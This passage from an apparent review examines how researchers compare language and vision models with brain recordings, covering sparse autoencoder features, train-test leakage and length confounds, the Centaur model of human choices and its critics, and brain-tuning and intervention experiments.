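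Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same layer equally well with different features. Suppose the activation for "dog" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one common to all animals and one specific to dogs, and "cat" works the same way. Dictionary A has a feature for animals, one for what is specific to dogs and one for what is specific to cats. Each word activates two features at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. Dictionary B has one feature for dogs and one for cats, each pointing along the sum of that animal's two directions. Each word activates one feature at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so the lower penalty favours B in training, even if later layers of the model use the animal direction.

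Researchers call this kind of division feature splitting. In a related problem called feature absorption, a dictionary's animal feature stays off for dogs because its dog feature already includes the animal direction. The features also depend on the dictionary's size, the value of λ and the design of the autoencoder. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025), which matches features of vision models to voxels, uses the same weights for encoding and decoding.

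A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, encourages general features. Its dictionary consists of nested sets of features, and the smallest set has to give a rough reconstruction on its own. Each larger set reduces the remaining error. A small set doesn't have room for a separate feature for every animal, so its features tend to capture widely useful information, and more specific features appear in the larger sets.

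### Predicting responses to 200 sentences

Lepori and colleagues compared a Matryoshka dictionary with one from a JumpReLU SAE, a common type in which a feature is active only above a learned threshold. Both dictionaries describe layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The eight participants heard each of the 200 sentences three times in a 7-tesla scanner, stronger than the usual 3-tesla machines. The researchers averaged each feature over the tokens (words or word fragments) in a sentence, and each voxel's response over the three repetitions.

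They also included the sentence's average surprisal. The surprisal of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it in context. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.001 has 6.9. Sentences with high surprisal tend to be harder for people to process.

For each voxel, Lepori and colleagues fitted the model on 160 sentences and tested it on the other 40, rotating the test set five times. They first kept the 8,000 features most strongly related to the voxel's response. They then used a LASSO regression, which sets most weights to zero, to select a few of these. Finally, they fitted a ridge regression, like the one used for linear predictivity, to the selected features and surprisal. Because they always included surprisal, they could measure how much the features added to what it predicted. On average, LASSO selected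 about 18 Matryoshka features per voxel.

The features did not significantly improve predictions beyond surprisal in voxels that respond more to difficult sentences, or in the middle frontal gyrus, one of five left-hemisphere language regions examined. The features did improve predictions in the temporal lobe and in voxels that respond more to either abstract or concrete sentences. In two datasets from 3-tesla scanners, the gain was also smallest in the middle frontal gyrus and largest in the anterior temporal lobe.

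The voxels that surprisal explains can't help us choose between accounts of the model's internals, because surprisal depends only on the model's output probabilities. Two models with the same output probabilities would predict these voxels equally well, even if they computed those probabilities differently.

The Matryoshka features predicted brain responses about as well as the original dense activations, while the JumpReLU features did slightly worse. But the Matryoshka dictionary had about 32,000 features and the JumpReLU dictionary about 16,000, and different teams trained them, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the nested structure.

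Within the Matryoshka dictionary, the 128 most general features predicted responses better than all the others combined. Lepori and colleagues checked that the more specific features were not just inactive. In each of the five groups, ordered by generality, between 37 and 51 features were active in at least 50 sentences. Chance matches could still have disadvantaged the specific features. Of the 10,846 specific features active in at least one sentence, about 11 would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance, compared with 0.1 of the 122 active general ones. These false matches are hard to filter out with only 160 training sentences. Lepori and colleagues also note that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its response may be too coarse to reveal specific features.

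Some of the general features had little to do with meaning. Two that often helped predict responses in language regions were active only on the first token. If such a feature has a value of 10 there, its average is 1 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.5 in a sentence of 20, so the average depends on sentence length in tokens. All 200 sentences had the same number of words, so a higher token count meant that more words were rare enough for the model to split into several tokens. Lepori and colleagues plausibly suggest that these features capture a kind of difficulty that surprisal misses, but the averaging created this signal.

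The selected features were more stable for groups of voxels than for single ones. When Lepori and colleagues repeated the selection on two separate halves of the sentences, how often each feature was selected across the abstract voxels correlated at 0.87 between the halves. But of the features selected in either half for a single voxel, only 24% were selected in both for an abstract voxel and 19% for a concrete one. As with circuits, several explanations can fit one voxel about equally well, so a list of 18 features shouldn't be taken as its definitive description.

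The features did lead to a new finding about the brain. Lepori and colleagues looked at voxels that responded reliably to sentences but tracked neither difficulty nor abstractness. Most were hard to predict, but 32 shared a set of features related to people, emotions and relationships. They searched 1,490 similar voxels for the same pattern and found matches concentrated near the left temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds. In the five participants with more than three matches, 80% fell within the expected area, compared with 23% of voxels that the features predicted well but with different signs. The search used no location information, so this is good evidence that the features captured a real property of these voxels. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* also found social and emotional content to be a main theme in the brain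 responses that language models explained poorly.

### Semantic features and reading times

Guo and colleagues had much more data per person: eight people each heard about six hours of stories. They trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 sorted the features into five types: semantic (shared meaning), syntactic (grammatical role), lexical (word form), prediction (related to the model's uncertainty about the next word) and other. Two annotators checked 500 features and disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of them. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded fMRI responses for layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, where the predictions were best.

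| Input to the brain-prediction model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Dense activations | 0.310 |
| All SAE features | 0.304 |
| Semantic features | 0.285 |
| All non-semantic features | 0.189 |
| Syntactic features | 0.127 |
| Prediction features | 0.087 |
| Lexical features | 0.019 |
| Random features, as many as the semantic ones | 0.198 |
| Random features with the same total variance as the semantic ones | 0.213 |

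The two random baselines matter because 41% of the features in this layer were semantic, and a larger set can predict better just because of its size. Semantic features did clearly better than both baselines. Features without semantic labels still reached a correlation of 0.189, so much of the signal does not require semantic features. Answers to about 100 plain questions about the text predicted brain responses almost as well as the semantic features, with a correlation of 0.278.

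Guo and colleagues also divided the semantic features into five kinds, such as spatial and emotional, and used earlier brain studies to predict which of five regions each kind would fit best. They marked 10 of the 25 combinations in advance, and six of the seven significant results were among these. The probability of doing this well by chance is 0.007. However, they required two earlier studies to support each marked combination, and one of the 10 had only one. They also list eight matching combinations in the text, which is inconsistent with the count of seven.

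Guo and colleagues then tested whether the semantic features predict how long people take to read a word. The baseline included the word's length, frequency, position in the sentence and surprisal. Adding the features raised the log-likelihood by 38.4 for 181 people who read stories one word at a time, and by 24.7 for the gaze durations of 84 people in an eye-tracking study. This behavioural test had stricter controls than the brain comparison, but it used different people and different texts.

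The reading-time evidence may also be weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues summarised the semantic features with 50 components. If each component had its own weight, twice the gain in log-likelihood would average about 50 even for useless predictors. The 76.8 for the stories would still be unlikely by chance, with a probability of about 0.01, but the 49.4 for gaze duration would be typical of chance, although Guo and colleagues report *P* < 0.001 for both. Random features gained only 2.1, much less than expected with 50 free weights, so the fits may have used fewer weights.

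### What the brain data can decide

Accurate brain predictions from sparse features don't show that the model computes with those features, because the dense activations predict the brain just as well. The two perform alike because any weighted sum of the reconstructed activations is also a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant: *w* · *x̂* = (*W*_dᵀ*w*) · *f* + constant. Any dictionary that reconstructs the activations accurately can therefore match their predictions, whatever its features are.

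Dictionaries can still differ in how well they predict responses, because recordings are limited. Suppose a voxel responds equally to all animals, and the training sentences mention only dogs and cats. The fit needs a weight of 1 on the animal feature in dictionary A, or 0.71 on each of the dog and cat features in dictionary B. Both fit the training sentences perfectly, but only A predicts the response to a sentence about horses, because there was no data to learn a weight for B's horse feature.

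The recordings would then favour A because the voxel responds similarly to different animals. But later layers of the language model might still use separate dog and cat features, in which case B would be the better account of the model. To find out, researchers have to change the animal feature in the model and see how its next-word predictions change.

Neither study measured how changing the features affects the language model's output. Lepori and colleagues say that criticisms of SAE features for lacking causal relevance do not apply to their method, because it only requires interpretable features that predict brain responses. Guo and colleagues replaced semantic features with their average values, but measured only the effect on brain prediction. They report that this lowered *r*² by 0.14, although the full model's *r*² was only 0.092. A squared correlation cannot fall by more than its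 starting value, so the 0.14 is either a different measure or a mistake.

Brain data help determine what a voxel responds to, for example whether content affects its response beyond the effect of surprisal. They can also show that a dictionary has lost information contained in the dense activations. *Back to the Feature* uses recordings from electrodes inside the skull to test which dimensions of a language model's representations contribute to brain alignment, instead of reporting one overall score.

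### Leakage, length and position

All of these comparisons assume that the predictable part of the brain signal is related to language processing. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) questioned this assumption in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, using three datasets from an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. That study compared 43 models and found that GPT-2 XL predicted brain responses best, and that models better at next-word prediction also predicted brain responses better. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the reanalysis in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (earlier version titled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*).

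One problem was leakage between training and test data. In the largest dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences. The 2021 study assigned sentences to the two sets at random, so the second sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set. Brain responses close together in time are similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that ignores the words and gives neighbouring sentences similar vectors and sentences from different passages unrelated ones. When they followed the original method with random splits, this baseline predicted brain responses at least as well as GPT-2 XL in all three datasets.

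When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, the baseline necessarily scored zero, while GPT-2 XL still predicted some of the signal. But the ranking of its layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers now doing best instead of the early and late ones favoured by random splits. Using brain responses to locate language processing in the model would therefore have led to opposite conclusions under the two kinds of split. Among models that take context into account, better next-word prediction was no longer significantly associated with better prediction of brain responses.

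Simple properties of the text explained much of what remained. In the passage dataset, the position of a sentence, the number of words in it and a fixed vector for each word accounted for more than 85% of the variance in brain responses that GPT-2 XL explained. Adding GPT-2 XL to these three properties significantly improved predictions in only 3.4% of voxels. Position and word count alone accounted for over 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained.

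Feghhi and colleagues describe how an untrained network can encode sentence length. One of the network's operations gives the activations a slightly positive average, so when researchers add up the activations over a sentence, longer sentences get larger totals. The token-count features that Lepori and colleagues found also encode length because of how researchers combine tokens, although in that case the researchers averaged over tokens instead of summing.

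These results do not undermine all brain comparisons. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets, and only one had used random splits. They also note that studies with longer, more natural stories often find that models better at predicting the next word predict brain activity better. Removing everything related to position could also remove real language processing, because in one of the three datasets, brain activity rises over the course of a sentence as its meaning builds up.

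Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, addresses the separate concern that models match the brain only because their activations have so many dimensions. Parra still found the correlations after reducing the number of dimensions and with new similarity measures. This makes it less likely that the match is a statistical artefact, but it could still reflect sentence length, which a smaller set of dimensions can also encode.

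Both SAE studies avoid the worst of these problems. Lepori and colleagues used separate sentences with the same number of words. In one replication, which used stories, they held out whole stories and excluded the first 100 seconds of each, where position effects are strong. Guo and colleagues also held out whole stories, but they describe no control for word rate or story position in their fMRI analysis. Adding both as predictors would show how much of the semantic features' advantage remains.

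### Newer models and stricter comparisons

GPT-2 XL, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B are small and old compared with the models in use in late 2026. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) tested nine more recent models on brain recordings of people listening to speech. For each layer, the study measured how long after the start of a word the layer best matched the brain's response. Later layers matched later responses, but not in untrained models. Models that also read ahead in the text had similar overall alignment scores but a much weaker match in timing. Comparing the order of processing can therefore distinguish models with similar overall scores, though a similar order doesn't mean that each step is the same.

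*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predict brain responses to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither surprisal nor the number of dimensions in a layer's representation explained which layers predicted them best. The study concludes that alignment may mostly reflect word meanings that brains and models both represent, and so provide little evidence about whether they share computations.

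AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, in *From Language to Cognition*, followed models of eight sizes through training on 300 billion tokens. The models' brain alignment tracked their knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their ability to use language for other purposes. In a shorter report on the same work, AlKhamissi (2025) found that alignment was strongly related to next-word prediction only up to about two billion training tokens. According to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), alignment peaked between two and eight billion tokens and then levelled off or declined.

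Current models train on far more text than that, and much of what they learn after that point goes beyond linguistic rules. If alignment with the brain's language regions has stopped rising by then, recordings from those regions are unlikely to show which explanation is correct for abilities the model learns later, such as solving mathematical problems.

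## The Centaur model, fitted to behaviour and then compared with the brain

Centaur is a language model that learned from people's choices in psychology experiments as well as from text, whereas the models in the comparisons above learned only from text. Its developers then compared it with fMRI recordings. It predicts both the choices and the recordings better than the model it started from, but researchers disagree about whether it reveals anything about how people think.

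Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote out 160 experiments as text to create a dataset called Psych-101, which covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices. Each text contains the instructions and then one person's whole session, including what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The model read all of this during training, but only its errors in predicting people's responses counted. Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights unchanged and added a small trainable correction to its layers. Where Llama computes *XW* from an input *X*, Centaur computes

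*Y* = *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂

The matrices *L*₁ and *L*₂ restrict the correction to eight dimensions, and α scales it. The added parameters amount to 0.15% of Llama's.

To measure behavioural fit, Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants and calculated the average negative log-likelihood of their responses, the same choice loss as in joint fitting. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58 and a collection of specialised cognitive models 0.56, where lower is better. These scores mean that the models typically gave the participants' actual responses probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. However, each cognitive model had one set of parameters for everybody, and Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers usually fit such models to each person. Centaur could use a person's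 earlier choices to adapt to them, which may explain part of its advantage.

Centaur also made good predictions for some experiments outside its training data. One was a new version of the two-step task. In the usual version, a person picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then picks an alien there who may hand over treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 on it, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a cognitive model (lower is better).

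### The two fMRI analyses

The main brain comparison used recordings from 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with either the magic-carpet story or an abstract one. Binz and colleagues stored Centaur's activations before each choice and after feedback, and reduced them to the components that explained 95% of their variance. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear mapping to two blocks of scanning and tested it on a third. They did the same with Llama, and also compared Centaur with a cognitive model and a network with random weights.

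Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's across the layers, and much better than the cognitive model did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a critical study of the model by Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), reports that Centaur's correlation peaked at about 0.37.

In the other analysis, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that fine-tuning on choices had not reduced Llama's resemblance to the brain in an unrelated setting. Centaur's correlations averaged 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference was not significant at any single layer. This is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning preserved the resemblance, but weak evidence that it improved it.

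Binz and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning Centaur on behaviour had aligned its internal representations with human neural activity. They see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition and leave developing that theory to future research.

Unlike in joint fitting, the recordings were used only to check Centaur after it had been fitted. They could support one of the compared models over another, but none of the other models was known to predict choices as well as Centaur.

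Better predictions of choices could by themselves produce better predictions of brain activity. Centaur's most accurate predictions were for the left motor cortex, and participants pressed the buttons with their right hands. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur's success in predicting choices may explain this result. A network that predicts the next button press more accurately should also better predict activity in the region that controls the press, however it computes that prediction.

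Centaur also predicted activity better than Llama in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, where earlier work had found signals related to learning from reward. Button presses are less likely to explain the improvement in these regions. But recent rewards help to predict the next choice, so fine-tuning could have made those rewards easier to decode from Centaur's activations without giving it the same learning rule as the brain.

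The cognitive model's low score is also hard to interpret. It predicted the magic-carpet choices slightly better than Llama did, and Binz and colleagues attribute its poor brain predictions to its less expressive representations. Centaur gave the linear mapping more features to choose from, as the video-game console's memory did.

### Predicting choices without the instructions

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to know what the task is. For each of the four tasks on which it had done best, they tried deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the person's choices, and replacing the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices remained.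 Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

The choices-only result is the strongest evidence for this, because the cognitive models had information about the task and Centaur did not. The other two results are easier to explain. Without the instructions, the text of a gardening task still described each tree and the points for planting it, so Centaur could work out much of the task. The order to answer "J" preceded a record of people who had never received it and who also pressed other keys, so ignoring it was the better way to predict their responses. However, a model meant to simulate people should respond to instructions as people do.

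Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it uses some of the information missing from them. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but not refuted the broader programme. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions before publication.

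Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. An analysis by Binz and colleagues suggests the same. In two experiments, on gambles and on choices between earlier and later rewards, Centaur exceeded the estimated noise ceiling. When they had it predict each response separately, its performance dropped to about that of the specialised models, roughly half the ceiling. But earlier choices can also be legitimate evidence about a person. Someone who has repeatedly waited for a larger reward is probably patient, and a good psychological model should learn that.

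The best evidence against a pure shortcut comes from other models. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101 and altered the text of 27 experiments for eight of them. They measured how much of the models' advantage over chance remained:

retention = (log *k* − NLL after the change) / (log *k* − NLL with the full text)

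Here *k* is the number of possible responses and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. Retention is 1 if the change leaves the NLL unchanged and 0 if the model falls to chance. Retention was 0.84 with the instructions removed. It was −0.12 when the instructions were cut to a minimum and the details of stimuli and feedback were replaced with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". It was −0.26 when little more than the choices remained.

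These models depend on what people saw and what happened after each choice. But a score below chance means that the altered text led the models to wrong predictions, because random guesses would score at chance even without that information. Some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar wording. Training new models on the altered texts would show how well choices alone can predict behaviour.

### Tests that a wrong model would fail

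*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur has not faced severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong model would probably fail, so it is unclear whether it reproduces many of the effects that inform psychological theories. The article also says that Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. A news story in Science (2025) reports critics' examples, such as Centaur's ability to recall too many digits and respond faster than any person.

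Binz and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In three experiments, they let Centaur continue from its own responses instead of a person's, which they consider a much stronger test than predicting the next choice. In the horizon task, people choose between two options, and exploring is more worthwhile when they have more choices left. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and both sought information about the less familiar option to a similar degree.

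Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and looked at how behaviour changed with the number of choices left. People explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not reproduce this. The two findings are compatible because a model can match people's average behaviour without adjusting to the situation as people do.

The gap between predicting and acting was clearer in a task with two options, one paying off 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials, the probabilities swapped. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama without the fine-tuning did. But when the two models made their own choices, Llama switched options more like the learner, while Centaur sometimes kept choosing the option that no longer paid well. Namazova and colleagues explain that this can happen because a rule that usually repeats the last choice predicts most trials correctly,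 since the learner rarely switches, but doesn't adapt when the rewards change.

By the same standard, the fMRI comparison was not a severe test, because a model that had only become better at predicting the next button press could also have passed it.

Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that even perfect predictions would not make Centaur a theory, because it proposes no mechanisms. They call it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to help find an interpretable theory of how people chose between two products in an experiment. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule did not. These choices suggested that people consider how many expert ratings are favourable, but also place extra trust in the best expert. A model built on this idea fitted the data as well as Centaur did. This is a good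 use for an accurate predictor, but it does not require Centaur to resemble the brain.

### Similar scores without the fine-tuning

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur's results in the two-step task with five general-purpose language models that had not been fine-tuned on Psych-101. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, had a negative log-likelihood of about 0.54, compared with Centaur's 0.51. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.095). They argue that Centaur's behavioural fit is therefore not evidence of a human-like mechanism.

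The conclusion is reasonable, but this experiment adds little support. The models, unlike the people, could look up a file that listed which aliens would give treasure on the upcoming trial. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld this information, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing between two options. They also estimated each model's probabilities by asking for the same choice 150 times at a setting meant to return the most likely answer, so the variation in those answers is a poor guide to the probabilities the model assigns. Da Pelo and colleagues caution against a strict comparison with Centaur's score.

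For the brain comparison, they asked three models to write down an activity level for each of 14 brain regions at every decision. Across regions, these numbers had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with people's fMRI responses. Centaur's peak of 0.37 instead measures how well its activations predict moment-to-moment changes in each region.

The prompt included example activity levels for the two choices of one trial, and the two sets of examples correlate at 0.89. In both sets, visual areas were much more active than deeper regions such as the thalamus. A model could therefore score highly by repeating the examples at every decision, without predicting any change in brain activity. On Centaur's measure, a constant answer like this would get no credit. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not comparable and that the models may have reproduced the examples. The experiment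 is a good reason to be careful with correlations across regions, but it does not show that other models match Centaur's result.

They also compared Centaur's design with four features they derived from theories of human learning, and found only one, the ability to retain information between a choice and its outcome. The count is low partly because Centaur's weights do not change during the task. But a network with fixed weights can still learn by updating its activations, as the recurrent networks fitted to choices did. Researchers would have to examine Centaur's activations to find out whether it does this.

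### Rivals that make the same choices

Some controls need only the existing recordings. Researchers could predict each region's activity from the button pressed, the reward and the stage of the trial, and check whether Centaur's activations improve these predictions more than Llama's do. Binz and colleagues tested versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions, and none predicted choices better than the original. Including these versions in the fMRI comparison would show whether fine-tuning raises the brain score regardless of its purpose.

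The models that Oh and Gobet trained could be compared with Centaur to control for behavioural fit. Several with three to eight billion parameters predict held-out people's behaviour at least as well as a reproduction of Centaur does. If their brain scores differed from Centaur's, the cause could be size or architecture, but not behavioural fit. This inference requires the models to match Centaur's fit on the two-step task in particular, and the match may not extend to new tasks. Eight of these models differed by at most 0.028 in negative log-likelihood on Psych-101, but by up to 0.244 on 18 other experiments.

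Even then, we could conclude little from equal brain scores, since very different vision models also get equal scores. It would be more informative to compare rival models for which researchers had predicted different neural results in advance. Suppose that one learner updates the value of both spaceships as soon as it sees the treasure. Another stores only the values of the aliens and works out the spaceships' values when the next choice appears. With the same stored values and the same choice rule, the two always make the same choices. But brain signals for the spaceships' values should change after feedback if the brain learns like the first, and only at the next choice if it learns like the second.

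The recordings and Centaur's stored activations cover both feedback and the next choice, but because the blood response is slow, the two must be far enough apart in time to distinguish their signals. Researchers could look for the change in values first in Centaur and then in the brain. If Centaur updated the values at feedback and the brain updated them only at the next choice, the recordings would be evidence against Centaur as an account of how people solve the task, however well it predicted their choices.

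## Experiments that intervene on the network, the stimulus or the brain

The proposed test of Centaur needs only existing recordings, but recordings alone cannot distinguish some rival accounts. The chain of neurons that looked like a line attractor is an example. In the fitted model, the last neuron sustains its own activity, while in the real circuit it only passes on what an unrecorded neuron sends it. An experimenter could test which is right by stimulating only the last neuron, at random times. For a chain of 100 neurons, the fitted model predicts that 76% of the extra activity will remain after three of the neuron's time constants, but the true figure is 5%. Because the timing of the stimulation is unrelated to the unrecorded neuron's activity, the correlation that distorted the fit does not affect the result.

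An intervention has to test something on which the accounts disagree. Exciting the start of the chain would be much less informative, because the last neuron could then stay active for some time under either account.

### Driving a network with brain activity

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, carried out a kind of interchange intervention, substituting brain activity for a network's own activations. They argue that the usual alignment scores measure shared variance, much of which may have nothing to do with recognising objects. If a layer corresponds to a brain region, the network should still reach the right answer when the region's activity replaces the layer's activations.

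Their network was VGG-16, which classifies photographs. For each layer *q*, they fitted a linear mapping *W* from the recorded responses *r* to the layer's activations for the same images. For new images, they then calculated

*P* = *g*(*Wr*)

where *g* is the part of the network after layer *q* and *P* is its probability for each class. The network never received the new images themselves. Sexton and Love did this with two human fMRI datasets and with recordings from areas V4 and IT of macaques.

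In the fMRI data, activity from every region examined let the network classify new images better than chance. Earlier comparisons had matched early visual areas with early layers and late areas with late layers. In this study, activity from every region, even the primary visual cortex (V1), produced the best classification when it was fed into the later layers. The monkey data gave the same result, although Sexton and Love recovered the usual match between early areas and early layers when they applied Brain-Score's method to those data. The claimed match between layers and areas therefore depends on whether researchers test how well a layer explains brain activity or how well that activity can drive the network's decision.

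One explanation is that early areas receive information about object categories from later ones. The timing of the monkey recordings supports this for V4. Spike counts in V4 helped predict later spike counts in IT before the reverse was true, but for the information that could drive VGG-16, IT led V4.

Another explanation is that the recordings were too coarse for the early layers, which hold fine detail about every part of an image. Sexton and Love replaced the brain data with 1,200 numbers summarising each image's pixels, and the early layers then worked best. They also found that noise added to one layer shrank in later layers. These controls show that the method has no general bias against early layers. But the pixel summaries had none of the noise of an fMRI scan, so they don't show that a scan of V1 could drive an early layer even if the two corresponded perfectly. Sexton and Love reply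 that anyone claiming a correspondence needs data good enough to support it. That is fair, but a failure with poor data is also not evidence against the correspondence. Running the test on VGG-16's own early activations, degraded to the quality of fMRI, would help to show whether coarse data could explain the failure.

The experiment intervened on the network but revealed mostly facts about the brain. VGG-16's later layers served as a fixed decoder for category information. The decoder's success shows that these layers can use a linear translation of brain signals, but not that the network and the brain produce those signals in the same way.

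### Training on brain recordings

Researchers can also change a network's weights so that it predicts recordings better, and then check what else changes. When they do this by adding a neural term to the ordinary training loss, as in joint fitting, it is sometimes called neural regularisation. Ahlert and colleagues cite an early example from vision, in which Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) aligned a network with recordings from macaque IT. They reported that this made the network's behaviour more like people's and made it more robust to adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors.

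Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, applied the idea to three speech models with about 90 million parameters each: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who each heard 6.4 hours of stories. For each person, they averaged a model's outputs over a stretch of audio and trained the model, together with a linear readout, to minimise

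L = Σ over *v* of (*yᵥ* − *ŷᵥ*)²

where *yᵥ* and *ŷᵥ* are the recorded and predicted responses of voxel *v*. They call this brain-tuning. Any further training might change a model, so they also trained versions on other targets.

| Training target | What the control tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI responses to other parts of the stories | Whether any fMRI data will do | Poorer brain alignment than before training, and generally poorer task performance |
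| The story audio alone | Whether more listening is enough | Task performance about the same as before |
| Activations of a larger speech model | Whether any rich description of the audio will do | Lower alignment with language regions, and equal or better task performance |
| Activations of the text model Llama 2 | Whether information about meaning is enough | Large gains on two tasks, slightly above brain-tuning |

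With the correct recordings, alignment with higher language regions rose by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. In all three models, that alignment depended less on simple properties of the sound. Brain-tuning improved performance on every task tested except recognising emotions, where results were mixed. The tasks included identifying speech sounds and the actions requested in spoken commands.

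The mismatched recordings show that the pairing of stories with brain responses matters. But the Llama 2 control weakens the inference that a more brain-like mechanism caused the better performance. Brain responses to stories contain information about meaning, and a speech model can apparently get similar benefits from a text model, without brain data. Moussa and colleagues found that the gains shrank as the speech models got larger, so the gains might be small for much larger models.

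Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained one model on fMRI recordings from three people, about 16 hours each. For people not used in training, the model needed only about a fifth as much fMRI data to match the original model's best brain predictions. It also improved predictions for 16 people in a separate dataset. A loss based on correlation across voxels worked best with up to six hours of training data, but the squared-error loss kept improving with more data while the alternatives levelled off. Performance on the two language tasks tested also improved, eventually matching that of a version trained on a text model's activations.

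Later work has made the controls stricter and tested transfer to other recordings. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, from October 2026, shifts each person's real recordings by between 7 and 55 hours of scan time relative to the stimulus. This preserves both the relations between brain regions and the signal's autocorrelation, whereas shuffling single time points would preserve only the relations. After training on the shifted data, the paper refits the readout on correctly aligned recordings. The model scored 0.073 below an untuned control and did worse in 996 of 1,000 brain regions, whereas tuning on aligned data had gained 0.036. Each configuration was run only once, but the results make it unlikely that the gain came from learning what fMRI signals generally look like.

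*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning speech models on fMRI also improves their predictions of electrical recordings from the surface of the brain. If tuning had only fitted the models to blood flow, this transfer should have failed. *RABBiT* (2026) extends brain-tuning to predict responses in new people with little or no data from them. These results are good evidence that tuning captures something shared across brains, but weaker evidence about how the original speech models work, since tuning changes them.

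### Removing what predicts the brain

Training in the opposite direction asks whether a model needs the information it shares with the brain. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 with the combined loss

L = 0.1 · L_language + 10 · L_brain

L_language is the usual loss for predicting words, and L_brain is the average of −*r*² over voxels, where *r* is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. A prediction head was trained to reduce L_brain, but gradient reversal flipped the sign of the training signal before it reached the language model, so the language model learned to make the head's predictions worse. Squaring *r* matters because a strongly negative correlation would mean that the language model still held information about the responses, which the head could recover by flipping the sign of its predictions.

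For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained models in the same way on fMRI images in scrambled order. They kept only the pairs in which the misaligned model predicted the brain significantly worse than its control but the two did not differ significantly at predicting words. Across more than 200 language datasets, the misaligned models did significantly worse overall. For GPT-2, however, the difference fell just short of significance on one fMRI dataset (*P* = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the other, where the training had removed less alignment. Models tuned towards the brain beat the scrambled controls in every setting and the original models in most.

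Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but they tested competence on the 200 datasets by training classifiers on the models' activations. The results show that linguistic information became harder to read out, not that the models had been using it. The models' word predictions were hardly any worse, at least on text from the fMRI experiments, so the models may not have needed much of the lost information.

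The scrambled control also removes little from a model, because the text can't predict scrambled recordings. A more demanding control would remove something that the text predicts as well as it predicts the real recordings but that has no special connection to the brain, such as a random selection of another model's features. If performance fell by the same amount, resemblance to the brain would not explain the drop.

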